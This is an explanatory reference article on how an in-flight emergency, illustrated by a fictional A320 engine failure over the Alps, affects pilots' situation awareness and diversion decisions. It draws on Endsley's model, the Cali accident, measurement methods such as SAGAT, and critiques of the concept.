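# Situation awareness when an emergency interrupts a normal flight, and whether plans made beforehand survive

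## What changes for pilots when an emergency begins

Airline pilots spend much of a flight keeping track of the aircraft's position, the weather ahead, the remaining fuel and the airports they could reach if they had to land early. Pilots and psychologists call the result situation awareness (SA, or "situational awareness"), meaning that the pilots perceive what matters around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. They build most of it while nothing is wrong. On a very small share of flights, an engine fails, a passenger collapses or smoke appears, and the crew has to choose somewhere to land. An event that takes a flight out of its normal procedures is called an abnormal event, and one that threatens safety is an emergency.

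Engine failure is the standard example, partly because crews rehearse it often in the simulator but hardly ever meet it in the air. In the 1960s jet airliners had about 40 engine shutdowns per 100,000 flight hours, according to *Engine Failure During Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. The rate for current engines is below 1, so most pilots of twin-engine airliners would finish a 20,000-hour career without one.

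### The flight before the failure

In a fictional example, an Airbus A320, a twin-engine short-haul airliner, is making a routine flight from Munich to Rome. Thunderstorms are forecast over southern Germany later in the day. The captain sits on the left and the first officer on the right.

Before each flight the captain decides which pilot will fly, as SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* explains, and the two normally share both roles over a day's work. On this flight the first officer is the pilot flying and the captain is the pilot monitoring. The US aviation regulator's guidance, the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), defines the pilot flying as whoever is controlling the aircraft's path at the time. That pilot keeps the role while the autopilot is steering, and hands over control before doing anything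 distracting. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations, intervenes if necessary, works the radio and reads the checklists. The captain is responsible for the whole flight in either role, so on this flight the captain will be busiest with the radio and the checklist and will also make the final decision on where to land.

Pilots' preparation on the ground gives them weather reports, notices about closed runways or broken equipment, a fuel figure, and an alternate airport, where they will go if they cannot land at their destination. *Resilience Through Appropriation*, by Zhang, Storath and colleagues, reports from interviews with professional pilots that they always prepare an alternate and keep checking during the flight that this plan B would still work. A flight to Rome might have Naples as its alternate, which is useful if Rome closes but not much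 use to a crew that loses an engine over the Alps.

Pilots board with a plan already made for losing an engine over high terrain. Under UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.POL.A.215 En-route*, guidance from the British regulator, airlines plot the highest ground along the route and work out whether the aircraft could stay level on one engine 1,000 feet above it. If it could not, planners assume the engine fails at the worst possible point and design a gradual descent that clears the obstacles by at least 2,000 feet.

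The pilots pick up the rest as they fly. Perhaps a quarter of an hour after take-off, the A320 is climbing through 28,000 feet near the Brenner Pass. Munich is some 80 nautical miles behind, and the pilots saw the weather there when they left. Innsbruck is almost directly below, in a valley, and Verona is about 100 miles ahead. The aircraft has enough fuel to reach Rome and then Naples, plus a reserve. Nobody has asked the pilots to memorise any of this, and they have no particular reason to say it aloud.

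### Control, identify, secure

Then the left engine stops producing thrust. NASA's *A320 Alerting Issues* lists what a crew would notice if this happened in cruise with the autopilot on, and the signs would be much the same late in the climb. A single chime sounds, an amber caution light comes on, and a message on the central display names the failed engine. The engine's readings fall towards zero. There may be a bang and some vibration, though a bang could also come from a burst tyre or a compressor surge, a breakdown of the airflow inside the engine that sometimes clears within a second. The pilots feel nothing unusual in the sidestick or the rudder pedals, because the autopilot is compensating for the uneven thrust.

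When an emergency begins, pilots are trained to aviate, navigate and communicate, in that order. SKYbrary's *Engine Failure in Cruise* (2025) puts flying the aircraft first because an engine failure in cruise is unlikely to cause a loss of control unless the crew mishandles it. With thrust on one side only, the nose swings towards the failed engine, and the autopilot or the first officer has to hold it straight with the rudder. The autopilot may disconnect if the correction needed exceeds its limit, so the first officer watches it closely.

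The aircraft also cannot stay at 28,000 feet. SKYbrary's *Driftdown Procedure* explains that an airliner's normal cruising altitude is almost always higher than it can hold on one engine. The crew therefore begins a driftdown, setting the remaining engine to maximum thrust and letting the aircraft descend as slowly as it can. Because other aircraft may be flying below, the usual guidance is to turn off the route before descending, unless the airspace is so crowded that turning would be worse, and to warn the controllers. Communication comes third in the order of priorities, but the emergency call should go out before the aircraft leaves its assigned altitude or as soon afterwards as possible. The captain can keep it very short, reporting the failure and the descent and then asking the controller to stand by.

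Once the aircraft is under control, the pilots work out together which engine has failed and how badly, because shutting down the healthy one would leave them with none. A complete failure is fairly easy to recognize, but a partial one is harder, and NASA's table lists the choice of whether to shut the engine down as a possible source of confusion. Meanwhile, warning lights may come on overhead for the electrical generator and hydraulic pump that the failed engine was driving, and a crew could mistake these for separate faults.

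Next the pilots secure the engine, which means making it safe. The first officer calls for the checklist and the captain works through it. On the A320 the steps appear on the central display. The captain brings the failed engine's thrust lever back and cuts off its fuel. The first officer confirms that it is the correct engine before the captain does anything irreversible. If there are signs of fire or serious damage, the captain also isolates the engine from the aircraft's other systems and discharges the extinguisher. The FAA says only one pilot should have their head down at any time. SKYbrary advises that, in most cases, the crew should choose an airport and turn towards it before trying to restart the engine, because modern engines rarely fail without a cause and a restart is unlikely to work.

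The handling phase runs from the first chime to the end of the checklist. It can take several minutes, during which pilots mostly put off the question of where to land.

### What one engine can and cannot do

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, and manufacturers must demonstrate this before a regulator will certify the design. But losing an engine reduces the aircraft's performance by more than the halved thrust suggests.

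An aircraft climbs on the thrust left over after overcoming drag, so losing an engine reduces its climb by a larger proportion than its thrust. The climb gradient is roughly thrust minus drag, divided by weight. For example, a heavy twin just after take-off might have total thrust equal to 26 percent of its weight and drag equal to 9 percent, which gives a gradient of about 17 percent. If one engine fails, thrust falls to 13 percent, drag stays at 9 or rises a little because of the dead engine and the deflected rudder, and the gradient drops to 4 percent at best, a loss of about three-quarters.

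The legal minimum is even lower. While the landing gear is down after take-off, the *Climb* section of US certification law in the Code of Federal Regulations requires only that a twin-engine aircraft climb at some positive gradient. From 400 feet above the runway, the Code requires a gradient of at least 1.2 percent, or 12 feet up for every 1,000 feet forward.

Thinner air also reduces thrust, which limits how high the aircraft can fly. On one engine, a typical airliner's ceiling is around 20,000 to 25,000 feet, according to Gebicki in the Australian publication *Traveller*. At that height the aircraft flies more slowly and burns more fuel per mile, so airports that were comfortably within reach a few minutes earlier may no longer be.

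Losing one hydraulic pump can also affect the landing. Depending on the design, it can take away the normal way of lowering the landing gear, the automatic brakes, the anti-skid system or the nose-wheel steering. Backups often cover part of this, but the crew may need a longer runway than it would have needed at the same airport before the failure. If the first approach goes wrong, the crew has to climb away on one engine, which is much more serious between mountains than over flat country. The A320's status display lists the limits that now apply, and the pilots have to read it before they can tell which runways are suitable.

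### Where to land

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. Crews divert for bad weather and sick passengers as well as for technical failures. When a twin-engine aircraft loses an engine, the crew has little choice about whether to divert. *Engine inoperative* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a US airline captain in that situation to land at the nearest suitable airport "in point of time". Captains of aircraft with three or four engines may carry on to another airport if they reasonably judge that to be as safe. More generally, according to SKYbrary, operators expect a twin with a failed engine to divert unless its destination is already close, and some manufacturers include an instruction to land as soon as possible in the checklist.

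The crew also has to choose an airport, and the nearest one may not be much quicker to reach. Innsbruck is almost directly below the A320, but an airliner in a normal descent needs about three nautical miles to lose 1,000 feet. From 28,000 feet it has some 80 miles to fly wherever it lands, unless the crew descends unusually steeply. Munich, behind the aircraft, is about that far away, so landing at Innsbruck would save hardly any time. Innsbruck also sits in a narrow valley, where climbing on one engine after a failed approach would be difficult. SKYbrary notes that the most suitable airport need not be the closest. Weather, runway length, the type of approach available and the fire service all count, with safety ahead of everything else.

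Pilots have many such considerations. The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed also mentioned free parking spots, the political situation on the ground, the airline's own facilities and whether passengers could continue overland, among other things. These considerations conflict on some flights, and several of the facts are in separate places, such as a chart, a printed weather report or someone's memory.

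To keep the discussion in order many European crews use a routine called FOR-DEC. Lufthansa set up a working group on crew cooperation in autumn 1992 with psychologists from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and the group wanted a memory aid for making decisions in the cockpit. Hörmann (1994), in *FOR-DEC*, presented the result as a framework for training airline pilots. Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams*, give the question that goes with each step. On the Munich flight the answers might run like this:

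| Step | Question | On this flight |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What is the matter? | Left engine shut down, no fire, plenty of fuel, aircraft descending |
| Options | What could we do? | Munich, Innsbruck, Verona, or on to Rome |
| Risks and benefits | What speaks for and against each? | Munich has long runways and the airline's engineers; Innsbruck has mountains; Rome is much further |
| The hyphen | Have we missed anything? | Is Munich's weather still what it was at take-off? |
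| Decision | What will we do? | Return to Munich, with Verona in reserve |
| Execution | Who does what, and when? | First officer flies; captain informs controllers, cabin crew and airline |
| Check | Is everything still all right? | Keep watching the storms and the good engine |

The working group put the hyphen in FOR-DEC to make pilots stop and ask whether they had left out anything essential before committing to a decision. The check at the end serves a similar purpose, since a decision that was right over the Brenner can be wrong twenty minutes later. Other airlines use different acronyms for much the same steps, such as DODAR at British Airways and SPORDEC at Swiss.

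Crews do not always have time for FOR-DEC. One pilot told Soll and colleagues about a fire on board that called for an immediate landing at the nearest possible airport, where going through the steps would only have made things worse. But after a contained engine failure with the other engine running well, the crew usually has some minutes to think, and the quality of the decision depends a good deal on the facts they gather in the first step.

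The pilots can rely on memory for the facts or look everything up again. Looking things up takes time when they are already busy. Memory is quicker, but it dates from before the failure, when both engines were working and the storms were still a forecast. This raises two questions for any crew in this position. Do the pilots still have in mind the understanding they built during normal flight, and does it still fit the aircraft and the weather? If they had decided before the chime where they would go in an emergency, can they still use that plan, or do they have to start again?

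## Situation awareness in Endsley's model

Both questions about the Munich crew depend on what makes up a pilot's understanding of a flight. Most researchers who study this use the account of Mica Endsley, an American engineer who began with fighter cockpits and later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. She published a definition in 1988 and the full model in 1995, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Wickens reviewed that work in *Situation Awareness* (2008) and found that researchers had since applied the concept to training, error analysis and design.

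### Three levels

Endsley's definition of situation awareness, quoted in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018), has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the elements of one's surroundings "within a volume of time and space", Level 2 is comprehension, and Level 3 is projection.

The elements are whatever matters for the task. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley sorted a pilot's elements into groups, including the aircraft's position relative to airports and terrain, its height and speed, the state of its systems, and the weather. The systems group covers how a fault affects what the aircraft can do, which the A320 crew has to work out from the status display.

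Suppose the A320's left engine had been failing slowly instead of all at once. At Level 1, the captain sees that the oil pressure is 45 in the left engine and 60 in the right. At Level 2, the captain notices that the left engine's oil temperature is also rising, which a faulty pressure sensor alone would not explain, and concludes that the engine is losing oil. At Level 3, the captain projects that the pressure, which has been dropping by 2 every minute, will reach its lower limit of, say, 15 in a quarter of an hour, and that the crew will then have to shut the engine down and descend over mountains. A pilot who read 45, knew it was within limits and looked away would have the right number in mind but no idea that the engine would soon have to be shut down.

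Endsley's model treats situation awareness, decisions and actions as separate stages, each leading to the next. Pilots who understand their situation can still choose badly, perhaps because they never learned the right procedure, and pilots who misunderstand it sometimes land safely. Endsley therefore holds that good awareness only makes good performance more likely. She also distinguishes awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the looking, listening and thinking that produce it.

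Endsley defines team awareness by whether each member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) adopt this definition for hospital teams in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*. By this definition, the two pilots of an airliner do not need identical knowledge. The first officer, who is flying, needs to know the speed and heading from moment to moment, the captain needs to know which checklist steps remain, and both need to know how high the ground is. Counting only what both pilots believe would be a poor test of their awareness because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, everyone in a team may share the same wrong belief.

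### How pilots keep up with a changing flight

People can attend to only a few things at once. Working memory, which stores what someone is currently thinking about, holds a handful of items and loses them within seconds unless the person keeps going over them. A cockpit presents far more information than that. Endsley thinks these limits affect novices and people in unfamiliar situations most.

Experienced pilots use long-term memory to get around the limits of attention and working memory. A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works. A pilot who knows that the left engine drives a particular generator and hydraulic pump does not have to interpret each overhead light separately after the engine stops. Endsley also uses the older psychological term schema for a stored pattern of a typical situation, such as falling oil pressure with rising oil temperature. A pilot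 who recognizes this pattern knows what it means, and usually what is likely to happen next, without working it out. The pilot then has only one thing to remember, an oil leak on the left, while a novice would have to keep track of the separate readings.

Mental models also supply default values, which a pilot assumes because they are usually true. The captain who has not looked up the wind at Verona still has a rough idea of it. Pilots could hardly function without such assumptions, and Endsley counts them as part of awareness. But a default feels much like a checked fact, and the captain may not remember whether the wind was looked up or assumed.

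Pilots form expectations from their mental models, the pre-flight briefing and what they heard a minute ago, and they notice expected information faster and more accurately than unexpected information. But a pilot who expects a clearance to 24,000 feet may hear 24,000 when the controller has said 23,000. With practice, pilots can carry out routine actions with very little attention. This frees them to think about other things, but Endsley notes that it also limits their awareness of new cues.

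The last part of the model explains what pilots pay attention to. Much of the time, they look for information that serves their current goal. The goal brings a particular mental model into use, which guides where the pilot looks and how they interpret what is there. Endsley calls this goal-driven processing. The pilot may then see from the updated picture of the flight that another goal has become more urgent. At other times, something conspicuous, such as a chime, a flashing light or a shudder, catches the pilot's attention whatever they were doing. She calls this data-driven processing, and she thinks people alternate between the two constantly.

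On the flight to Rome, the captain might be comparing winds at different altitudes to save fuel. When the chime sounds, the captain reads the engine message, drops the fuel question and starts looking for whatever bears on controlling the aircraft and identifying the fault. Pilots need both kinds of processing, searching for information that serves the current goal and noticing cues that should change it. A captain who ignored the chime and went on comparing winds would be in trouble, and so would one who chased every new message without returning to the route ahead. After an engine failure, nearly all the conspicuous cues are about the engine, and the crew gets no alert that a storm has reached Munich.

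### Awareness for one goal and not for another

Because goals determine which elements matter, Endsley can judge awareness only relative to a goal. She illustrates this with an accident near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. An American Airlines Boeing 757 with a very experienced crew was arriving from Miami an hour and a half late. The pilots accepted the controller's offer of a different runway and had to reprogram the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along a route the pilots enter. They wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R, so they entered R. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali, and the crew did not notice for more than a minute.

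The pilots then spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back towards the right course while still descending. They knew their altitude, but according to Endsley there is no indication that they had any idea how close the terrain was. The ground proximity warning sounded, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

Endsley describes the Cali pilots' awareness as local. Their display clearly showed the line they had programmed, which helped them with the single goal of following it. Global awareness, in her terms, extends across goals and lets a person see which should now come first. The pilots were trying to get back on course when they needed to stay above the mountains. They knew their altitude, but it meant little without the height of the ground to compare it with.

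A change of goal can therefore make a pilot's awareness inadequate even if the pilot has forgotten nothing and every remembered fact is still true. Over the Brenner, the A320 crew know all they need for flying to Rome: the distance, the fuel they will have left on arrival, and that Munich's weather was fine for departure. Once an engine fails, the goal is to land fairly soon on the other one. The crew now need to know how long the runway at Verona is, whether the aircraft could climb away from a failed approach at Innsbruck, and what the cloud is like at Munich now. They may never have looked these things up, because they had no reason to before the engine failed.

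### Which errors people report

Endsley turned her three levels into a classification of errors, with subtypes under each level. Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, applied it to reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential NASA scheme in which pilots, controllers and others describe incidents they were involved in. They identified 262 errors of awareness. The examples in the last column show what each type might look like on the Munich flight.

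| Level | Type of error | Share of errors | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information was there but nobody monitored or observed it | 35.1% | A new weather report for Munich arrives and neither pilot reads it |
| 1 | Information was not available | 13.0% | Nobody tells the crew that Verona has closed its runway |
| 1 | Information was hard to detect | 11.1% | Turbulence hides a slight engine vibration |
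| 1 | Misperception | 8.7% | The captain misreads a runway length |
| 1 | Memory loss | 8.4% | The captain read about a broken landing aid before take-off and has forgotten it |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | 6.9% | The pilots do not know what the lost hydraulic pump operated |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | 6.5% | A pilot new to the A320 interprets its warnings as if it were a Boeing |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | 4.6% | The crew assumes the usual light wind at Innsbruck |
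| 2 | Other | 2.3% | |
| 3 | Wrong projection, all types | 3.4% | The crew expects the storms to keep moving at their present speed |

About 76 percent of the errors were at Level 1, 20 percent at Level 2 and 3 percent at Level 3. The most common error by far was not looking at information that was available, often because the person was busy with another task. Only about one error in twelve involved forgetting.

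That last figure does not measure how often an emergency makes pilots forget. Most of the reports cover incidents on flights without an emergency. People also report what they noticed, and a pilot who has forgotten a fact may never find out that it would have helped.

The balance between levels may also depend on the setting and on who classifies the reports. Schulz and colleagues applied Endsley's scheme to 200 consecutive reports of critical incidents in German anaesthesia and intensive care. They found awareness errors in 163, of which 76 were at Level 1, 63 at Level 2 and 24 at Level 3. Level 1 therefore accounted for just under half of the errors, compared with three-quarters in the aviation reports. This was despite a coding rule that favoured Level 1, because they assigned any chain of related errors to its most basic level. If a doctor had not attached an oxygen monitor and so failed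 to realize that the patient was short of oxygen, they coded only the missing monitor.

The two experts who read the German reports agreed in 90 percent of cases on whether there had been an awareness error, but in only 67 percent on the level of the error. Their agreement on the level had a kappa of 0.48, which statisticians usually call moderate. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts settled the remaining cases by re-reading and discussion.

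One of those cases is directly relevant to how an emergency affects memory. An anaesthetist took over a patient who had needed a massive blood transfusion, after what the anaesthetist called a detailed handover. Shortly before leaving the operating theatre, the anaesthetist connected a fresh infusion bag. Long extension tubes on the same line had filled with concentrated adrenaline, which the new infusion flushed into the patient, and the patient's systolic blood pressure rose to 250. Schulz and colleagues could not tell whether the outgoing doctor had never mentioned the tubes or the anaesthetist had heard about them and forgotten, and they recorded both possibilities. Often a report written afterwards cannot settle this question, which matters because a better handover would help if the tubes were never mentioned, and better memory aids would help if the anaesthetist forgot.

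### Freezing the simulator

Researchers can get closer to what pilots have in mind by asking them during the flight, as in Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Pilots fly a simulator, and the experimenter freezes it at a moment they cannot predict and blanks every display. The pilots then answer questions about the flight from what they know. The experimenter scores their answers as right or wrong against the simulator's data, usually allowing some margin on numbers.

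The questions come from an analysis of the pilots' goals and can cover all three levels. Over the Brenner, an experimenter might ask the A320 crew for the aircraft's altitude, then whether it could hold that altitude on one engine, then how much fuel would remain if they turned back now. Because the freeze comes at a random time, pilots cannot prepare by memorizing instrument readings just beforehand.

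Stopping a flight to ask questions could change how people fly. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies in which Endsley tested this and found that the freezes did not intrude on normal behaviour. Pilots flying simulated air combat performed no worse with stops of up to two minutes, and they could still report on the situation five or six minutes after a freeze began, with no sign of forgetting. Ordinary working memory would have lost the information long before, so Endsley took this as evidence that experienced people keep much of their picture of a situation in long-term memory.

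The experiment showed that pilots' awareness can last through a quiet pause of five or six minutes. That is roughly as long as a crew might spend handling an engine failure, but the experiment did not show that awareness would last through one. The pilots in the frozen simulator only had to answer questions, whereas the A320 crew would be flying a descending aircraft and reading a checklist.

The technique also works on people who are only watching. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, showed 20 air traffic controllers re-creations of real operational errors, in which controllers had let aircraft come too close together. The researchers questioned them during the re-creations and used the answers to map how they divided their attention among the aircraft and the details of each flight. Because the participants could not affect the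 traffic, their answers did not measure the quality of their decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues list several weaknesses of freezing. Researchers can't do it on a real flight. It may also measure memory rather than awareness, since a pilot who can't recall a minor detail may still understand the situation. This second weakness is serious for cockpits, where displays are provided so that pilots don't have to remember everything. A captain who can't quote the fuel figure but knows where to find it has not lost awareness of the situation.

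A rival method, the situation present assessment method (SPAM), deals with this by leaving the displays on. The experimenter asks questions while the pilot or controller keeps working, and records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. Someone who knows the answer, or knows where to look, replies quickly. But the questions add to the workload and can point people to information they would otherwise have missed.

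Other measures also have problems. Pilots can rate their own awareness after a flight, but those who flew well tend to remember being well aware, and those who missed something do not know they missed it. An eye-tracker can show that a pilot looked at the oil gauge, but not that the pilot took in the reading. Performance scores are easy to collect, but an expert can fly well with a poor understanding of the situation.

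Endsley (2021) compared the two questioning methods in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, using 243 studies. SAGAT was better than SPAM at detecting differences between experimental conditions, and the two predicted performance about equally well. She also found little support for the complaint that SAGAT only tests memory. Endsley invented SAGAT, so an independent review would be useful, but many of the 243 studies come from other laboratories.

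Another difficulty with using SAGAT to study emergencies is that its questions can prepare pilots for the failure. An experimenter could freeze the simulator just before the engine fails and again after the checklist, then compare the answers. However, a pilot asked about the nearest suitable runway during the first freeze would be reminded of it, and so be better prepared for the failure than a pilot on an ordinary flight. The experimenter could avoid this by questioning one group of crews before the failure and a different group after it, but would need twice as many pilots.

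### Whether "loss of situation awareness" explains anything

Critics have objected that the three levels are too linear, as if a pilot first collected data, then understood it and only then looked ahead. Some prefer the perceptual cycle model, in which expectations guide what people look at and what they find revises those expectations. In *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, Chen (2025) compared both models, and a third built around startle, on two real incidents.

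Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that the levels are degrees of awareness and that people need not pass through them in order. A captain who projects that the storms may reach Munich will ask for the latest weather, so a Level 3 projection leads to a search for Level 1 information. A pilot who knows the aircraft well can understand that a hydraulic pump has failed without seeing its warning light. I think this reply describes her theory accurately, since the 1995 paper already included the alternation between goals and cues. However, that paper's diagram shows the levels as three boxes in a row from left to right, which makes it easy to read them as steps in a sequence.

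The more serious dispute is about the phrase "loss of situation awareness", which investigators and journalists often give as the cause of an accident. Endsley herself found that problems with awareness were a major causal factor in 88 percent of the major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 that involved human error.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, warned that such explanations can be circular. An investigator might say that a crew flew into a mountain because they had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is that they flew into the mountain. Flach accepted the term as a name for something worth studying, but objected to treating it as a cause.

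Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) extended this criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models*. They argued that situation awareness and complacency, another common term in accident reports, both replace one broad label with another without breaking it down into anything more specific. Such explanations are very hard to disprove because almost any mistake fits them.

In *The Danger of Losing Situation Awareness*, Dekker (2015) argues that pilots in trouble are always aware of something. When investigators write that a crew lost awareness, they are comparing what the crew knew with what they, knowing how the flight ended, think the crew should have known. The gap then looks like a personal failing, and the crew is blamed for it. For Dekker, the useful question is why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time.

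Endsley answered Dekker in the same year, in *Situation Awareness: Operationally Necessary and Scientifically Grounded*. She mainly argues that researchers can measure awareness separately from the outcome. With SAGAT, they score a pilot's answers before anyone knows how the flight will end, and the scores could prove unrelated to performance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) had already defended the concept against Dekker and Hollnagel on similar grounds. Endsley also denies that finding poor awareness amounts to blaming the pilot. She treats it as a starting point for questions about displays, workload and training, much as she did with the navigation display at Cali.

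Flach's objection about circular reasoning can apply to accident reports, but not to the experiments, where the evidence for poor awareness comes from the pilots' answers. The 88 percent figure came from people reading accounts of flights that had already ended badly, so it would be weak evidence that poor awareness causes accidents even if every classification were correct. An investigator can avoid the circular reasoning with independent evidence of what the crew believed, such as a remark on the cockpit voice recorder or a route typed into the flight computer. The letter R that the Cali pilots entered is evidence of this kind, and the chart shows why they thought it was right.

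An experimenter who measures awareness in a simulator must still decide which facts the pilots ought to know. Nguyen and colleagues observe that models of individual awareness assume that there is a true state of affairs that can be known, and that expert or standard performance can define good awareness. These assumptions cause no problems for a fact such as the distance to Verona. But two competent captains could disagree about whether Innsbruck is a suitable airport for an A320 flying on one engine, and scoring only one answer as correct would count one of them as unaware.

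## Four ways an emergency can spoil a pilot's understanding

Suppose an experimenter questions some crews just before an engine failure and others just after the checklist, and the second group gives worse answers. An instructor or display designer could not tell from this what to fix, because a crew's answers can get worse for several reasons. Over the Brenner, the captain may no longer be thinking of a broken landing aid at Innsbruck that came up in the briefing. The captain may remember Munich's weather accurately, but only as it was at take-off. The first officer may know how much fuel the aircraft would have left at Rome, although it is no longer going there. Both pilots may think the generator warning light indicates a separate electrical fault, when the generator was lost because the engine failed.

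Forgotten awareness, like the captain's knowledge of the landing aid, is no longer in the pilot's mind. Outdated awareness was true earlier but is not now. Irrelevant awareness is true but concerns the wrong question. Mistaken awareness rests on a wrong understanding of the aircraft or the event. These categories were created for this reference to organize the evidence and are not standard in aviation psychology.

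These four kinds of error are grouped by what went wrong with the pilot's understanding, whereas Endsley's three levels group errors by which part of it was faulty. A pilot who never looked at a gauge and one who read it but forgot the reading have both made a Level 1 error, though they need different help.

| Kind | Usual place in Endsley's levels | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Level 1, as memory loss | The pilot recognizes the old fact on seeing it, and it still holds | A reminder |
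| Outdated | Level 1 facts that nobody refreshed, or a Level 3 projection that nobody made | The belief was right at some earlier moment and is wrong now | An update |
| Irrelevant | Level 2, what a fact means for the current goal | The belief is right, but the present decision does not depend on it | A new question |
| Mistaken | Level 2, with effects on the other two | The belief was wrong from the start, and the pilot fits new facts to it | A new explanation |

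### Forgotten awareness

Pilots in flight rarely forget anything completely. In *An Introduction to the Concept of Situation Awareness*, Pew borrows a theory that Sanford and Garrod devised to explain how people understand text. In this theory, explicit focus contains the few things a person is thinking about now. Implicit focus contains the rest of the current situation, which comes to mind quickly when something touches on it. Memories of what the person has taken in during the flight and general knowledge are stored more deeply, and recalling them takes considerable effort or a strong cue.

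On this account, the broken landing aid at Innsbruck may have been in the captain's implicit focus while the crew was looking at the route ahead. The engine problem then occupies both kinds of focus, and the landing aid remains only in the record of the flight. The captain could still retrieve it, but nothing on the engine checklist is likely to prompt the captain to do so.

This suggests testing the pilot by showing the fact exactly as it stood before the failure, adding nothing new, and seeing whether the pilot recognizes it and can use it. If so, the fact was only out of mind, and a remark from the other pilot or a note on the flight plan would have brought it back. A pilot who doesn't recognize the fact may have lost it for good or may never have taken it in.

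Pilots can also forget a conclusion but remember the facts behind it. A captain might remember how long Innsbruck's runway is but forget having decided that the airport was a bad place to climb away on one engine. In Endsley's terms, this loss is at Level 2. A reminder of only the runway length would leave the captain to work out the conclusion again.

### Outdated awareness

A pilot can remember everything correctly and still be wrong, because the aircraft has moved. In an invented example, an aircraft is at 20,000 feet, flying 6 nautical miles a minute, with three airports along its line of flight. Airport B is 25 miles behind, A is 30 miles ahead and C is 80 miles ahead. The crew plans to return to B, the nearest, in an emergency. An engine fails, and the pilots spend eight minutes dealing with it on the same heading, flying another 48 miles.

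| Airport | Distance when the engine fails | Distance eight minutes later | Miles to fly from there, allowing for descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 25 behind | 73 behind | 73, plus the turn |
| A | 30 ahead | 18 behind | 60 |
| C | 80 ahead | 32 ahead | 60 |

B has gone from nearest to farthest, though no one made an error. A pilot who says "return to B" at the end of the checklist is repeating a plan that was right eight minutes ago.

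The last column allows for the height the aircraft has to lose. The FAA's *Arrivals*, a handbook chapter on descending towards an airport, gives the same rule of thumb for jets that applied over the Brenner, three miles for every 1,000 feet. If the crew has held 20,000 feet and the airports are near sea level, the aircraft needs about 60 miles to get down. A sample chart in the chapter shows 58 miles from 21,000 feet and 52 from 19,000, so 60 is slightly cautious. A is 18 miles away and C is 32, but the aircraft now has to fly about 60 miles to land at either.

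To reach A or B, the crew must also turn round, which takes about 12 miles at that speed. The aircraft can descend during the turn, so a return to A still takes about 60 miles. B is farther away than the distance needed to descend, so the turn lengthens the trip there to about 85 miles. Keeping to the old plan would therefore add about 25 miles, or some four minutes. This is much less than a pilot might expect from the distances, though it would matter if there were smoke on board.

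The problem gets worse if the aircraft loses height while the crew is busy. If it had drifted down to 14,000 feet by the end of the checklist, A and C would each need about 42 miles, while B would still need about 85.

Recognizing outdated awareness requires knowing when a belief was true. The belief that B is the nearest airport was true when the engine failed, but became false within the next minute, when A became closer. The pilots then have to update that belief and whatever they worked out from it, such as flying time and fuel on landing. The FAA chapter likewise requires pilots to revise their descent figures in flight as altitude, weather and wind change.

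Some facts also go out of date faster than others. The aircraft's position is out of date within a minute, a weather report may last for half an hour or longer, and the length of a runway hardly ever changes. After the handling phase, a crew can therefore trust some of what it remembers and should check the rest, starting with whatever changes fastest.

Awareness becomes outdated when nobody refreshes a Level 1 fact, but a pilot can guard against this at Level 3. A captain who has worked out that A will be behind the aircraft in five minutes has already allowed for the aircraft's movement.

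### Irrelevant awareness

Pew defines a situation partly by the information and knowledge it calls for. Most changes during a flight are too small to create a new situation in this sense, but Pew counts an autopilot disconnecting as one that does, whether or not the crew expected it. An engine failure surely qualifies too. After one, the first officer's figure for the fuel left at Rome may still be accurate to within a few kilograms, but it no longer helps anyone decide where to land.

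A belief is called "irrelevant" here only in relation to a particular decision, and it may be useful again ten minutes later. The word would be wrong for a whole subject, such as fuel or weather. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots* (Endsley, Farley and colleagues, 1998) argues that the elements of awareness "never become irrelevant or unimportant, just secondary" at certain times. Pilots need at least some awareness of every element at all times, or they could not notice when a secondary one became important.

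An emergency can also make a previously unimportant fact matter. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, give the example of a 16-knot crosswind, which may be no great concern on two engines but critical with one failed. With one engine failed, the pilot needs the rudder to counter the uneven thrust, especially when climbing away from a failed approach, and also to line the aircraft up with the runway in a crosswind. If both require rudder in the same direction, there may not be enough. A captain who noted 16 knots at Munich and rightly thought nothing of it still has an accurate, current figure after an engine fails, but that wind may now be critical.

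The emergency therefore spoils the captain's understanding at Level 2, where pilots judge what facts mean for their goals. None of the categories in Endsley's error list fits this well, because the captain saw the wind, understood it and projected it correctly for the goal at the time. Any error comes later, when the captain does not reassess the same figure.

There may be nothing in the cockpit to prompt the captain to do so. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that pilots can't reliably judge whether information is relevant by its source or by the sense it arrives through. They can judge this only to the extent that they recognize what the information means for the flight. An engine failure sets off a chime, but the wind at Munich still appears as the same number in the same place, even though it may now matter more.

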